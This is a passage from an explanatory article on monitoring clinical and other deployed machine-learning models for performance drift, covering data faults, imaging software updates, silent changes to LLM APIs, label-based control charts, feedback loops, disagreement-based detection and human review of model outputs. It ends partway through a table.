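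Counting the empty fields before the software fills them solves this. If 2% of results are usually missing, the count rises from about 4 a day to about 14 on the first day of the fault. If a range check rejects the 6.7 before the software fills empty fields, the software may treat that field as empty and enter 120, hiding a fault that a doctor could have seen. The system should therefore count rejected values separately and mark filled values on the reviewer's screen.

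### Estimating what a fault costs

A hospital that knows 5% of its glucose values are wrong still has to estimate how much worse its model has become. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this before any new labels arrive. The method separates changes in the population from changes in how the data pipeline records it. In the paper's running example, a music service predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening can fall because people listen less, which makes them more likely to leave, or because a failed lookup enters zeros for people who listen as much as before.

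Existing methods assume one cause or the other. Importance weighting gives more weight to labelled past cases that resemble current ones, which assumes that the population changed. Optimal transport pairs each current record with a past one and uses the past record's label, which suits a recording fault. Leest and colleagues tried both on the music data. When listening had really fallen, importance weighting misjudged the model's F1 score by 0.01 and optimal transport by 0.41. After a failed lookup, the errors were 0.16 and 0.05 respectively. When listening fell and the lookup also failed, the errors were 0.11 and 0.36, and assuming that performance had not changed did better, with an error of 0.06.

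Their own method reproduces both changes on old data:

1. Find out which steps of the pipeline have changed, from records such as the share of failed lookups, the age of a stored summary or the software version.
2. Damage the labelled reference cases in the same way. If age is now missing from 60% of live records and the software fills in 33, do the same to 60% of the reference cases.
3. Weight the reference cases so that they match the live population on fields the fault has not touched.
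4. Run the model on these cases and score it against the known labels. The result is the estimate of current performance.
5. Repeat with one fault undone. The difference between the two scores is the estimated gain from repairing it.

In tests on twelve public datasets with missing-value faults, the average error in the estimated F1 score was 2.6 points, compared with 4.0 for importance weighting and 4.8 for assuming no change. The method was usually the most accurate in the other tests as well. The repair estimates seem to be the more useful part. In week 6 of a twelve-week simulation with five faults, the lookup of user profiles failed for many users, but repairing it would have gained little. A less conspicuous fault in payment types did the most damage that week. In week 9, the most damaging fault was a change of monetary units. Without the weighting in step 3, the method would have estimated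 that fixing the units made the model slightly worse.

The researchers introduced the faults themselves and, in the main experiments, specified which ones were present when they ran the method, although finding faults is often the hard part. Step 3 also assumes that people who match on the unaffected fields still have the same outcomes, so the method cannot detect concept drift. In week 8 of the simulation, the share of subscribers leaving nearly doubled and performance fell sharply, but the estimate did not show the drop.

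### Mammography equipment

Rules about values are less likely to catch equipment changes, because every pixel can be valid while the image still differs from those the model learned from. The tripled recall rate that Rotalinti and colleagues mention comes from a screening service in north-east Scotland, where researchers ran a commercial AI product, Mia, on 55,916 past examinations. With a threshold tuned to the site, Mia recalled between 8% and 13% of women each month when the X-ray machines ran version 1.7 of their software, and between 24% and 39% when they ran version 1.8. The service upgraded four machines on different dates and the recall rate jumped after each upgrade, so a change in the women attending is unlikely to explain it.

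The human readers' results did not reveal the problem. The first reader's monthly recall rate ranged from 4% to 7% before the upgrade and from 3% to 8% after it, and sensitivity and specificity stayed about the same. An affected image could look like an ordinary mammogram to a radiologist. The researchers found the cause by reading the image headers, the blocks of data stored with each image.

A monitor could have raised the alarm sooner in two ways. A weekly chart for each machine would show a rise in the AI's recall rate from 10% to 30%, which means about 22 recalls instead of 8 if the machine screens 75 women a week. A rule that compares the software version in the header with the versions used in validation would flag the first image from an unvalidated version. Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026), in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, collected headers from 498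 UK machines of seven models and found two to seven software versions in use for each model, along with many image-processing settings, some specific to one centre. Manufacturers store those settings in different parts of the header, so the rule has to be different for each make.

A new software version number is not enough to predict whether a model will perform worse. *The impact of updated imaging software* tested models that identify malignant breast lesions from ultrasound measurements of tissue stiffness. After a software update, two of the models improved (one from an AUROC of 0.872 to 0.934) and a third fell from 0.894 to 0.847.

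The newest evidence from live use comes from *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), which ran Google's mammography system at 12 sites without showing its results to the readers. The team had set the system's threshold with images from about 2016. In late 2023 it recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, against 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. Cancer outcomes take years to collect, so the team used the recall rate as a warning. After two weeks they reset the threshold, aiming for a recall rate no more than 2 percentage points above the first reader's. One service then met the target, at 6.7% against 4.7%, but the other was still at 10% against 4.7%. The system separated cancers from healthy breasts about as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.98. Newer machines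 were probably part of the cause, but readers had also become more selective and the proportion of women with cancer differed between the two periods, and the recall rate alone cannot separate these effects.

### Automatic realignment of scores

Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, proposed to reset the scores automatically and without labels. The group included staff of Kheiron Medical Technologies, which makes Mia. Their method, unsupervised prediction alignment, gives each new score the value that held the same rank in the reference data:

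new score = F_ref⁻¹(F_cur(old score))

F_ref and F_cur are the cumulative distributions of the model's scores on the reference images and on recent ones. If the top 10% of scores used to start at 0.30 and now start at 0.45, the method turns 0.45 into 0.30, and the old threshold works again. The cases stay in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change, and the method cannot restore a lost ability to tell cancers from healthy tissue.

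The researchers tested the method on mammograms from three scanners that their model had not seen. On one, Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) rose from 0.30 to 0.65. On the other two, the index hardly changed, but the method brought sensitivity and specificity back into balance. About 250 recent cases were enough. The researchers also simulated a software update by sharpening the images. The method adapted quickly but not immediately, because it used the previous two weeks of cases and was still fitting the old images in the first week.

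Realignment depends on the share of people with disease staying about the same. Matching the two distributions forces the model to flag the same share of cases as before, whatever the reason for the change. In the bad winter, the uncorrected chest X-ray model flags 52 films a day and misses 4 of the 40 that show disease. Realignment returns the number of flags to the usual 36. If the scores of healthy and diseased films follow bell curves of equal width, sensitivity falls from 90% to about 77%, and the model misses about 9 diseased films a day. The correction also hides the problem, because the daily count of flags looks normal.

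Roschewitz and colleagues advise against automatic correction when the cause of a shift is unclear, and suggest waiting a few days so that people can investigate. If the new prevalence is known, the hospital can resample the reference set to match it. It would also be wise to keep charting the uncorrected scores, since the corrected ones can no longer serve as a warning.

### Replaying a fixed test set

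When a supplier updates an AI product, a hospital can compare the versions on the same cases. According to *Monitoring AI Software Updates in Mammography*, which summarizes a 2025 study by Taib, James and colleagues, two versions of one product had AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.94 on 600 cases from a UK test scheme for human readers. The difference was not statistically significant.

Similar overall results can hide many changes in individual cases. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran versions 1.7 and 2.1 of Transpara on 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations. Of the 737 cancers found at screening, the old version gave 642 its highest score and the new one 689. This clear improvement combines 58 cancers that gained the top score with 11 that lost it. Both radiologists had rated three of those 11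 as at least moderately suspicious. Of the 200 cancers that appeared between screenings, the old version gave 90 the top score and the new one 89, but 23 had gained that score and 24 had lost it.

A replay, which reruns stored cases through the model, should compare outputs case by case. If the software always gives the same output for the same input, even one unexplained difference shows that something has changed. This check needs no labels or statistics, though labels are needed to judge whether the change is an improvement. Replay cannot reveal a fault in the glucose feed or a new X-ray machine, because the stored cases never pass through either. Storing raw records and running them through the whole pipeline tests somewhat more of the pipeline.

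### Silent changes to language models

A hospital that uses a supplier's large language model over the internet may not know when to run a replay. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) measured how often such models change. The researchers sent hourly requests to 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) for more than four months. Each request asked for a single token (a word or piece of a word) and the probabilities the model had given to the candidate tokens. A shift in these probabilities between one 24-hour window and the next suggested a change. The researchers found 37 suspected changes at 29 (15%) of the endpoints.

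Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected models with openly published weights. A provider can change the serving software or numerical precision of such a model, even though customers might expect it to stay fixed. The researchers could not confirm the changes because they could not look inside the systems. Two providers declined to give details, and one of them, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly.

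Some providers do not reveal probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the text of the answers, and reports using it on 131 endpoints from 34 providers. It relies on low-temperature sampling, in which the model nearly always picks its highest-scoring token. If two tokens are almost tied, a tiny change in the model can switch the answer from one to the other. The paper also cites three incidents in 2025 in which altered standing instructions changed the behaviour of Grok, the chatbot on X.

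Tests this sensitive also respond to changes that make no difference to patients, so they are useful mainly as a signal to rerun the model on a labelled set of the hospital's own cases. The results of that rerun are harder to interpret for a language model than for an image model, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. A single changed answer is therefore little evidence that the model has changed. The hospital has to run each case several times, and on 200 cases a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85% is only ten more errors per run.

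## Tracking the error rate with and without labels

A hospital that has labels, or confirmed answers, can count the model's errors instead of inferring problems from changes in the model's inputs. Labels also reveal concept drift, which no test on inputs alone can detect. But the hospital needs many labels, and some of those it collects will be misleading, partly because of the model itself.

### Choosing an error rate

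Discrimination is a model's ability to separate people who have a disease from people who don't, and the usual measure is the AUROC. Calibration is a separate property. If a model gives 100 patients a 30% risk and 30 of them have the disease, it is well calibrated for those patients.

A model's calibration can fail while its discrimination stays the same. Suppose a model correctly gives 100 patients a 30% risk, and then a fault halves every predicted probability. The patients stay in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change, but those 100 patients now have a predicted risk of 15%, and a doctor who treats everyone above 20% treats none of them. The simplest check on calibration is to divide the number of actual cases by the number the model predicted, which here gives 30/15 = 2. This ratio can be close to 1 even when the model overestimates risk in old patients and underestimates it in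 young ones, because the errors cancel. A calibration curve can reveal some of these errors because it compares predicted and actual risk at each level of predicted risk.

For a model that only flags cases, there are several rates to choose from. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged films that show disease, and the negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of unflagged films that don't. Here are the rates for the chest X-ray model:

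| Measure | Ordinary day | Sensitivity falls to 80% | Disease twice as common |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| Specificity | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| PPV | 50% | 47% | 69% |
| NPV | 98.8% | 97.6% | 97.3% |
| PPV divided by prevalence | 5.0 | 4.7 | 3.5 |

Only sensitivity distinguishes the fault from the bad winter. The last row shows lift, a measure that Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024) describe in *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, a review of monitoring methods. Lift is meant to correct PPV for changes in prevalence, on which PPV depends heavily. In this example lift overcorrects, and falls much further in the winter than after the fault.

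If patients under 35 have 6% of the films and disease is equally common at all ages, a drop in sensitivity to 50% in that group lowers overall sensitivity only from 90% to 87.6%. A hospital therefore has to calculate the rate separately for each group it wants to protect, which requires enough labels from each group.

### How many labels a test needs

Suppose the hospital labels n diseased films and counts the misses. The usual miss rate is p₀ = 0.1, and the fault raises it to p₁ = 0.2. The observed rate varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). A one-sided test at the 5% level raises an alarm when the observed rate is more than 1.645 standard deviations above 0.1. For an 80% chance of an alarm after the fault, that limit must lie 0.842 standard deviations below 0.2:

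0.1 + 1.645 · √(0.1 × 0.9 / n) = 0.2 − 0.842 · √(0.2 × 0.8 / n)

Solving for n gives:

n = [(1.645 × 0.3 + 0.842 × 0.4) / 0.1]² = 8.303² ≈ 69

Only one film in ten shows disease, so the hospital needs about 690 random films to find 69 diseased ones. The formula is an approximation. Misses come in whole numbers, and an exact calculation gives 78 diseased films, with an alarm at 13 misses or more. The approximate figures are close enough to compare different choices:

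| What the hospital tests | Random films to label | Every film labelled | 10 films labelled a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity, 90% to 80% | 690 | 3.5 days | 69 days |
| Overall error rate, 10% to 11% | 5,730 | 29 days | 573 days |
| Sensitivity in patients under 35, 90% to 80% | 11,500 | 58 days | More than 3 years |

The first two rows describe the same fault, but measuring overall error takes eight times as many labels because most films are healthy and the model handles those as well as before. In the last row, the hospital could save effort by labelling only young patients' films, but it would still wait 58 days for 690 of those films to arrive.

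The test on the share of flagged films needed about 11,400 films, or 57 days, to detect this fault. Using labels reduces that to under 4 days if the hospital can label every film. At 10 labels a day, the labelled test is slower than the unlabelled one, though it doesn't rely on prevalence staying constant.

### Control charts

A hospital that repeated this test every week would get a false alarm about every 20 weeks. Control charts, which come from industrial quality control, have limits designed for repeated checking. The simplest kind, the Shewhart chart, tests each period separately. With 20 diseased films a day and an alarm at 7 or more misses, false alarms occur about once in 14 months. After the fault, though, only 9% of days have 7 or more misses, so the alarm takes between 11 and 12 days on average.

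Other charts carry information over from one day to the next. An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) gives the latest result a weight λ and the previous average a weight of 1 − λ, so old results gradually fade. A CUSUM chart, the kind that Luis and colleagues used for AI outputs, adds up evidence for a particular fault:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + wₜ)

For the X-ray model, t counts diseased films. The weight wₜ is the logarithm of how much more likely the result would be with the fault than without it:

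- if the model missed the film, wₜ = ln(0.2/0.1) = +0.693
- if the model found it, wₜ = ln(0.8/0.9) = −0.118

One miss takes the chart from 0 to 0.69, and six found films in a row bring it back to zero. Because of the floor at zero, a good year can't build up credit that would delay the next alarm. The weights add up to an average fall of 0.037 per diseased film while the model works and an average rise of 0.044 after the fault. The hospital picks an alarm limit according to how many false alarms it can tolerate. With one false alarm a year, a standard approximation gives:

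| Diseased films labelled | Alarm limit | Average delay | Additional missed cases by then |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 a day (every film labelled) | 5.3 | 5 days | 10 |
| 1 a day (10 random films labelled) | 2.6 | 44 days | 88 |

The CUSUM chart takes less than half as long as the Shewhart chart, at a similar rate of false alarms. In the first row, it uses about 104 diseased films, more than the 69 for a single test, because the chart runs all year and the single test has a 5% chance of a false alarm per use.

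The weights have to be set for a fault of a certain size. With these weights, the chart tends to rise only if the miss rate is above 14.5%. If sensitivity fell from 90% to 87% and stayed there, the miss rate would be only 13%, so the chart would keep falling back to zero and might not signal for a very long time. To detect smaller declines, a hospital needs many more labels and a second chart with different weights.

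### Late and selective labels

The calculations so far assume that every label is correct and available the same day. For a model that predicts death within 30 days, the labels are incomplete until 30 days have passed. If X-ray labels took that long, the delay in the first row of the table would be 35 days instead of 5, and 70 more cases would be missed. Andersen and colleagues suggest checking a 30-day mortality model against deaths within 5 days, which is faster but would miss a fault that affects only later deaths.

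Selective labels are harder to deal with. Hospitals investigate patients who seem likely to be ill, and they judge this partly from the model's output. Suppose the hospital confirms disease with a CT scan, and scans every patient with a flagged film but only 10% of the others. On an ordinary day it confirms all 18 diseased cases that the model flagged and, on average, 0.2 of the 2 that the model missed. Apparent sensitivity is 18/18.2, or 99%. After the fault it is 16/16.4, or 98%. True sensitivity has fallen by ten percentage points, but the hospital's figures show a fall of about one.

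Statisticians call this verification bias and have known about it in diagnostic tests since at least the 1980s. If the hospital picks the 10% at random, it can correct the figures by counting each confirmed miss ten times, which brings them back to 90% and 80%. If doctors choose whom to scan, the right factor is no longer ten and depends on their reasons for choosing. The choice of labellers and their reliability are a separate source of error.

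### Outcomes that the model has changed

The hospital can record every patient's outcome correctly and still misjudge the model's error rate. Jean Feng, a biostatistician at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), has studied this problem with colleagues there and at the FDA. One of their papers, *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023), uses a model that predicts which patients will make an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days. When the predicted risk is high, doctors can book an early follow-up appointment.

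Suppose the model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would return without an appointment. Doctors book appointments for 80 of the 100, using no information beyond the flag, and an appointment halves the risk. Then 16 of those 80 return, along with 8 of the other 20. The observed PPV is 24%, but it would have been 40% without the appointments. If doctors come to trust the model and book appointments for all 100, the observed PPV drops to 20%. The model seems to get worse because people act on it. Retraining it on these outcomes would lead it to rate high-risk patients as fairly safe.

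The NPV is biased in the other direction. Doctors give appointments to the riskier patients, so the patients without appointments do better than average, and the model's negative predictions look more reliable than they are. This selection can cause false alarms or hide a real decline, depending on which error the hospital monitors.

*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) gives the real example of TREWS, a system that predicts septic shock and alerts doctors. Doctors using it ordered antibiotics sooner and more often, and studies linked it to fewer deaths. How likely doctors were to respond to an alert also depended on their previous experience with the system, so the bias can change over time even if the model and the patients don't.

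One remedy is to weight untreated patients more heavily. In the example, 20 of the 100 flagged patients had no appointment, so each counts five times, and 8 × 5 = 40 recovers the true figure. This works only if the hospital knows each patient's chance of going untreated and that chance is never zero. The more accurate and trusted the model is, the closer that chance gets to zero. If only 2 of 100 flagged patients go untreated, each counts fifty times, and a single return to hospital moves the estimate by 50 points.

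The 2022 paper uses no weights. It follows only patients who received standard care and checks whether outcomes have changed among those with the same predicted risk. Feng and colleagues prove that this comparison is valid under either of two conditions. The first is that, among patients with the same prediction, the decision to treat is unrelated to how they would have done without treatment. The second allows doctors to act on things the data don't record, such as how ill a patient looks, as long as the resulting bias stays constant. For example, if untreated patients with a predicted risk of 30% have always had an actual risk of 25%, a rise to 35% still indicates a change of ten points.

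The second condition seems more realistic, but it can stop holding just when the model starts to fail. Doctors who suspect a fault may start relying on their own judgement, which changes who goes untreated. In a simulation where this change coincided exactly with the fault, the chance of detection dropped by 30%. Feng and colleagues consider such exact timing unlikely, since doctors would have to know when the model began to fail.

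They also simulated doctors who trusted the model too much and treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%. When the fault affected mainly high-risk patients, detection took much longer, because few of those patients remained in the untreated group. The doctors' trust made little difference to detection time when the fault affected low-risk and high-risk patients alike.

The paper's real-world test used records of 2,434 surgical patients at UCSF and a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after an operation. The researchers trained the model on patients up to May 2019 and simulated monitoring from December 2019. The chart began to rise in May 2020 and raised an alarm in late 2020. Several things had changed by then, including the hospital's use of anti-nausea drugs and the kinds of patients having surgery. The alarm is only moderate evidence of a fault, because the researchers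 had allowed a 20% chance of a false alarm over the monitoring period. The chart raised no alarm for a second version of the model, which they retrained after every 10 patients. In simulations, retraining also delayed or prevented alarms, usually because it had repaired the model first.

The 2023 paper compares ways of monitoring the readmission model in twelve simulated settings. The method that ignored the effect of treatment gave erratic results. It was the fastest to raise an alarm when the fault affected all patients, but partly because the observed PPV had already fallen when the hospital began using the model. In other settings it was among the slowest. Of the methods that adjusted for treatment, the best was consistently one that looked for any group of patients whose predictions were more extreme than their actual risk. This method needs no weights, but an alarm can also mean that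 the model was badly calibrated from the start.

Randomly assigning follow-up appointments removes the need to guess why doctors treat some patients and not others. Feng and colleagues found that it sped up detection when the fault affected outcomes for patients given an appointment, the less common choice in ordinary care, but slowed detection when the fault affected outcomes for patients without one. The best-performing method gave similar results with randomized and ordinary data, so a hospital could reasonably do without a randomized trial.

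A related option is a hold-out set, a group of patients who receive standard care whatever the model predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of models that influence what they predict, describes hold-out sets as a source of unbiased outcomes but says they are difficult to set up for models that predict readmission or death. The difficulty is partly ethical, since a doctor would have to ignore a warning that may be correct. The review also covers CheckerBoard, a method meant to distinguish drift caused by the model from drift caused by something external. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes a more basic test, in which intervening on a set number of cases shows whether predictions affect outcomes at all. Its pseudocode for monitoring repeats the test because the answer can change over time.

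### Estimating failure from disagreement

When labels are late, selective or distorted, one option is to monitor the model without them. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) propose D3M, a method meant to react only to harmful shifts. It compares the deployed model with other models that fit the training data about equally well. The models should agree on familiar cases. If they start to disagree, the training data no longer determine the right answer, and the deployed model may be wrong.

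Training hundreds of models would be expensive, so D3M varies only the last layer of a neural network:

1. Train the network with a last layer that produces a probability distribution over scores for each case instead of a single set of scores. The average prediction is the model's official answer.
2. Draw a random sample of m held-out cases from the original source. Labels are unnecessary.
3. Draw K alternative sets of answers from the distributions. For each set, calculate the share of the m cases on which it differs from the official answers, and record the largest share.
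4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times to build a reference list of largest shares.
5. After deployment, take m recent cases and calculate the largest share in the same way. Raise an alarm if it reaches the top 10% of the reference list, or whatever level the hospital has chosen.

Suppose m is 50 and the top 10% of the reference list starts at 8 disagreements. If 50 recent films produce 12 disagreements, the monitor raises an alarm. The hospital doesn't need to keep the training data to run this check, which helps where privacy rules restrict storage.

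The researchers tested D3M on three datasets in which models were known to do worse on the new data: heart disease records from different hospitals, photographs of everyday objects, and microscope slides of lymph nodes from different hospitals. The table gives the share of trials in which each method raised an alarm, at an intended false alarm rate of 10%. Detectron is an earlier disagreement method that needs the training data and further training after deployment. BBSD tests only the model's outputs.

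| Method | Heart records, 10 cases | Heart records, 50 cases | Photographs, 10 cases | Photographs, 50 cases | Slides, 10 cases | Slides, 50 cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D3M | 38% | 69% | 40% | 74% | 89% | 99% |
| Detectron | 24% | 82% | 37% | 83% | 97% | 96% |
| BBSD | 13% | 46% | 7% | 12% | 16% | 87% |

These results are impressive for such small samples (50 cases is a quarter of a day's X-rays), but they are noisy. On the heart records, D3M's detection rate with 50 cases had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points over ten runs, and its detection rate with 20 cases was 25%, lower than with 10. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this shortcoming and say that the method needs careful tuning.

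They also used hospital records to predict death within 14 days. A model trained on data from before 2018 performed about as well in later years, and D3M raised few alarms over that period, fewer than the methods they compared it with. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and then added older patients, performance fell clearly, and D3M and all the other methods detected the drop. The first result is better evidence for D3M, because it is supposed to improve on other methods by avoiding alarms over harmless shifts.

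The paper also proves that the false alarm rate is at most the chosen level plus a term that shrinks exponentially as the training set grows, and that with enough recent cases the method detects a harmful shift with high probability. The proof applies to an idealized version for yes-or-no predictions, which searches all the models that fit the training data well. The practical version samples only a few of them, which may not be representative. Even with unlimited recent cases, the idealized version can fail if the deployed model is poorly trained, because the alternative models may then disagree with it more on the old data than on the new.

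A bigger limitation is that the guarantee covers disagreement between models, while a hospital wants to know about errors. The theory defines a harmful shift as one that increases disagreement, and gives a condition under which this implies more errors. That condition appears impossible to meet for any real shift. It requires disagreement between two models to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where κ is an upper bound on the total variation distance between old and new inputs (the largest change in the probability of any event) and ε is the model's original error rate. But "these two models disagree" is an event, so its probability can rise by at most κ. The link to actual errors therefore rests on the experiments.

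All of this assumes that the correct answer for a given input stays the same. When a virus displaced the bacterial infections in the fever example, the alternative models would have agreed and been wrong, because they were all trained on the same earlier patients and would still have treated fever as a sign of sepsis.

### Testing for data shift and harm separately

Dolin and colleagues write their two-stage proposal as a pair of hypothesis tests. Write D for the joint distribution of the data and M for the model's performance, with 0 for the time before deployment and 1 for now. The first test has the null hypothesis D₀ = D₁. If it finds a change, the second test has the null hypothesis

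M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ

where τ is the largest drop in performance that the hospital considers acceptable. If the second test also rejects, the next step is to find out which patients are affected, collect labels for them and recalibrate the model. Each test has a stated error rate, which is the main advantage over occasional manual checks.

The tolerance τ makes the second test more relevant to patients but increases the number of labelled films it needs. If the hospital accepts a drop of up to 5 points in sensitivity, it has to show that sensitivity is below 85%, not just below 90%. If sensitivity is really 80%, the sample-size formula gives about 342 diseased films instead of 69. Collecting them takes 17 days if the hospital labels every film, or nearly a year if it labels 10 a day.

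The paper therefore recommends getting more information from each label. In sequential testing, the hospital checks the result after every label and stops when the evidence is strong enough, using limits that allow for the repeated checks. For the original test of 90% against 80%, a standard sequential test would need roughly 43 diseased films on average if the fault is present and 37 if it isn't, compared with a fixed 69. Active labelling chooses the cases likely to be most informative. A third approach uses cheaper substitutes for labels. A recent version, prediction-powered monitoring, combines a few confirmed labels with predicted ones. Dolin and colleagues list label scarcity as an open problem at every stage of their scheme.

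Making the second test wait for the first could save many labels but cause long delays. For the X-ray fault, a first test on the share of flagged films would take about 57 days. Only then would the hospital start collecting labels for the second test, which could have finished in 4 days. If there were only concept drift, an unlabelled first test would never trigger the second. Dolin and colleagues include a test for concept drift in the first stage, but it needs labels too. It seems safer to label a small random sample continuously and use the shift tests to decide when to label more.

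### Monitoring methods in use

Andersen and colleagues looked for every publication that described a specific way of monitoring clinical AI. Their searches up to November 2023 returned 13,329 separate items, of which 39 qualified. A third of the 39 were opinion papers or narrative reviews, and another third were simulation studies. Only 9 reported testing or using the method in a clinic.

Measures of accuracy such as sensitivity, specificity and predictive values were by far the most common, appearing in 27 sources. Eleven sources described discrimination, always including the AUROC, and six described calibration. Only three described performance in separate groups of patients, and one of those had put it into practice. Few sources explained why they chose a particular measure, and the reviewers suspect the choices were based more on tradition than on evidence. Some of the methods designed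 for clinical AI appeared in only one source each, without independent testing.

The review found one official guideline on methods, which gave little advice about measures or statistics and seemed to assume that correct labels would be freely available. Dolin and colleagues cite another review, which found that only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

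The literature has grown quickly since 2023, but labels are still lacking. Luis and colleagues, for instance, had no confirmed diagnoses in their 2026 study, so they could not chart the AI products' error rates.

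## Case review before a decision is made

A reviewer can stop a wrong output without waiting for a label. To do this reliably, the reviewer needs information that the model lacks, a judgement formed independently of the model's answer, enough time to examine the case, and the authority to override the model.

If any of these is missing, review may protect nobody. When the hospital's software fills an empty glucose field with 120, a doctor who sees only that value and the risk score has no reason to object. A doctor with the patient's chart might, but only with time to open it. The order of work also matters. Suppose that readers who judge every X-ray before seeing the model's answer catch three quarters of the diseased films it misses, and that readers who see its answer first catch a quarter. With these invented shares, the fault that cuts the model's sensitivity from 90% to 80% has the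 following effect:

| What the readers do | Missed per day before the fault | Missed per day after it | Additional misses in 30 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| See only the flagged films | 2 | 4 | 60 |
| See every film, after the model's answer | 1.5 | 3 | 45 |
| Judge every film first | 0.5 | 1 | 15 |

The model's misses double in every row of the table, but independent reading prevents three quarters of the harm. The table leaves out correct flags that readers wrongly dismiss. It also assumes that the new misses are as hard to spot as the old ones. The signs of disease that a model usually misses are often faint, so readers would probably catch more of the misses from a fault that hid obvious disease.

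### The broken-leg argument

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl gave an example of what a person can add to a formula. A formula gives a 90% chance that a certain man will go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. The formula has no term for broken legs because hardly anyone in its data had one. Anybody who knows about the leg can make a better prediction than the formula.

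Many of the abnormalities missed by the chest X-ray system in *Deployment and validation of an AI system for detecting abnormal chest radiographs* were broken ribs and collarbones, which were very rare in its training films. A radiologist who reads in the notes that the patient fell downstairs knows to look at the ribs.

Meehl thought that formulas usually predict better than clinicians, so he did not mean this as a general licence to override them. The danger is that people see broken legs where there are none. Suppose a model is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and five of its errors involve a real broken leg. A reviewer who overrides only those five raises the number of correct answers to 905. Another reviewer also overrides 50 ordinary cases, in which the model is right 90% of the time. This corrects 5 more answers but spoils 45, so the total drops to 865. For yes-or-no answers, overriding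 increases the number of correct answers only if the model is wrong in more than half of the cases that the reviewer picks.

Concept drift can reverse that calculation. The hypothetical sepsis model's flags were right 80% of the time before the virus arrived and only 20% of the time afterwards. A doctor who dismissed 50 flags at random would have been wrong about 40 times before the virus and right about 40 times after it. Hearing that a virus was going round would have been enough for the doctor to know that the flags had become unreliable.

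### A child-welfare hotline with wrong scores

Some of the best field evidence for human review comes from a software fault. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect should be investigated. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each call from 1 to 20, using records of earlier welfare contacts, criminal cases and behavioural health. If the score for a child's risk of removal from home is 18 or more, the tool labels the call a "mandatory" investigation, which workers can decline only with a supervisor's approval.

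Some of the tool's database queries returned zeros in error, so the tool displayed wrong scores for some calls. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared the workers' decisions with both versions. The comparison covered 11,802 calls and excluded those without a score, those that the county had to investigate by law, and those linked to an open investigation.

Workers sent for investigation 66% of the calls labelled mandatory, and 57% of those that should not have had the label. They followed wrong labels less often, but still more than half the time. This doesn't prove that they deferred to the tool, because a call that just misses the threshold may deserve an investigation too. Their earlier decisions suggest more strongly that they did. Before the tool arrived, they investigated 58% of the calls that would have earned the label. With the tool, they investigated wrongly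 labelled calls about as often, although those calls should be less risky on average.

Workers did much better when the tool understated the risk. Among calls displayed with scores of 11 to 15, they chose to investigate almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. For calls that should have had the mandatory label, the displayed score made little difference to their decisions, even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low. The investigations mostly supported these choices. Social workers accepted for services more than half of the investigated families whose risk had been understated, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in the same band.

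When the tool overstated the risk, workers treated most calls much like correctly scored ones and made noticeable corrections only in the highest band. Whether people correct overestimates or underestimates more may depend on the job. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Maryland judges who received miscalculated sentencing recommendations. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high but were more likely to follow mistakenly low ones for violent offences.

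The hotline workers met the conditions for effective review fairly well. They heard the call, which the model did not use, and had the access and time to look up the correct records behind the score. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. They needed a supervisor's approval, which limited their authority but did not remove it. The researchers think that several of these conditions helped, but they analysed past decisions and could not vary the conditions one at a time. They also ask whether people hired after the tool arrived would do as well.

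A "wrong" score in this study is one that differs from the recalculated score, which is itself only a prediction. Many of the errors were mild. The county's records also change as a case develops, for example when officials identify a different person as the perpetrator. An investigation could add information that raises the recalculated score, which would make the decision to investigate look like a correction. The researchers expect such changes to affect the scores less than the zeros did. Since social workers assess only the families they visit, the study can't show how many calls were rejected by mistake.

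### Experiments with unfamiliar cases

At the hotline, the software was faulty but the types of call appeared to stay the same. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, tested the reverse, where the software works as designed but the cases differ from its training data. One model predicted whether defendants would break the terms of pretrial release, and was trained on defendants aged at least 25. Another predicted whether defendants would reoffend within two years, and was trained on defendants aged at least 26. For both models, the unfamiliar cases were younger defendants. A third model predicted which of five professions a person had from an online biography. It was trained on biographies of at least 281 characters, and the unfamiliar cases were shorter ones.

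For each task the researchers recruited 1,296 crowdworkers, who do small paid jobs online. Each judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. Only three of the six groups in each task saw the model's predictions while deciding, so the last row of the table covers only those groups:

| | Pretrial violation | Reoffending | Profession |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
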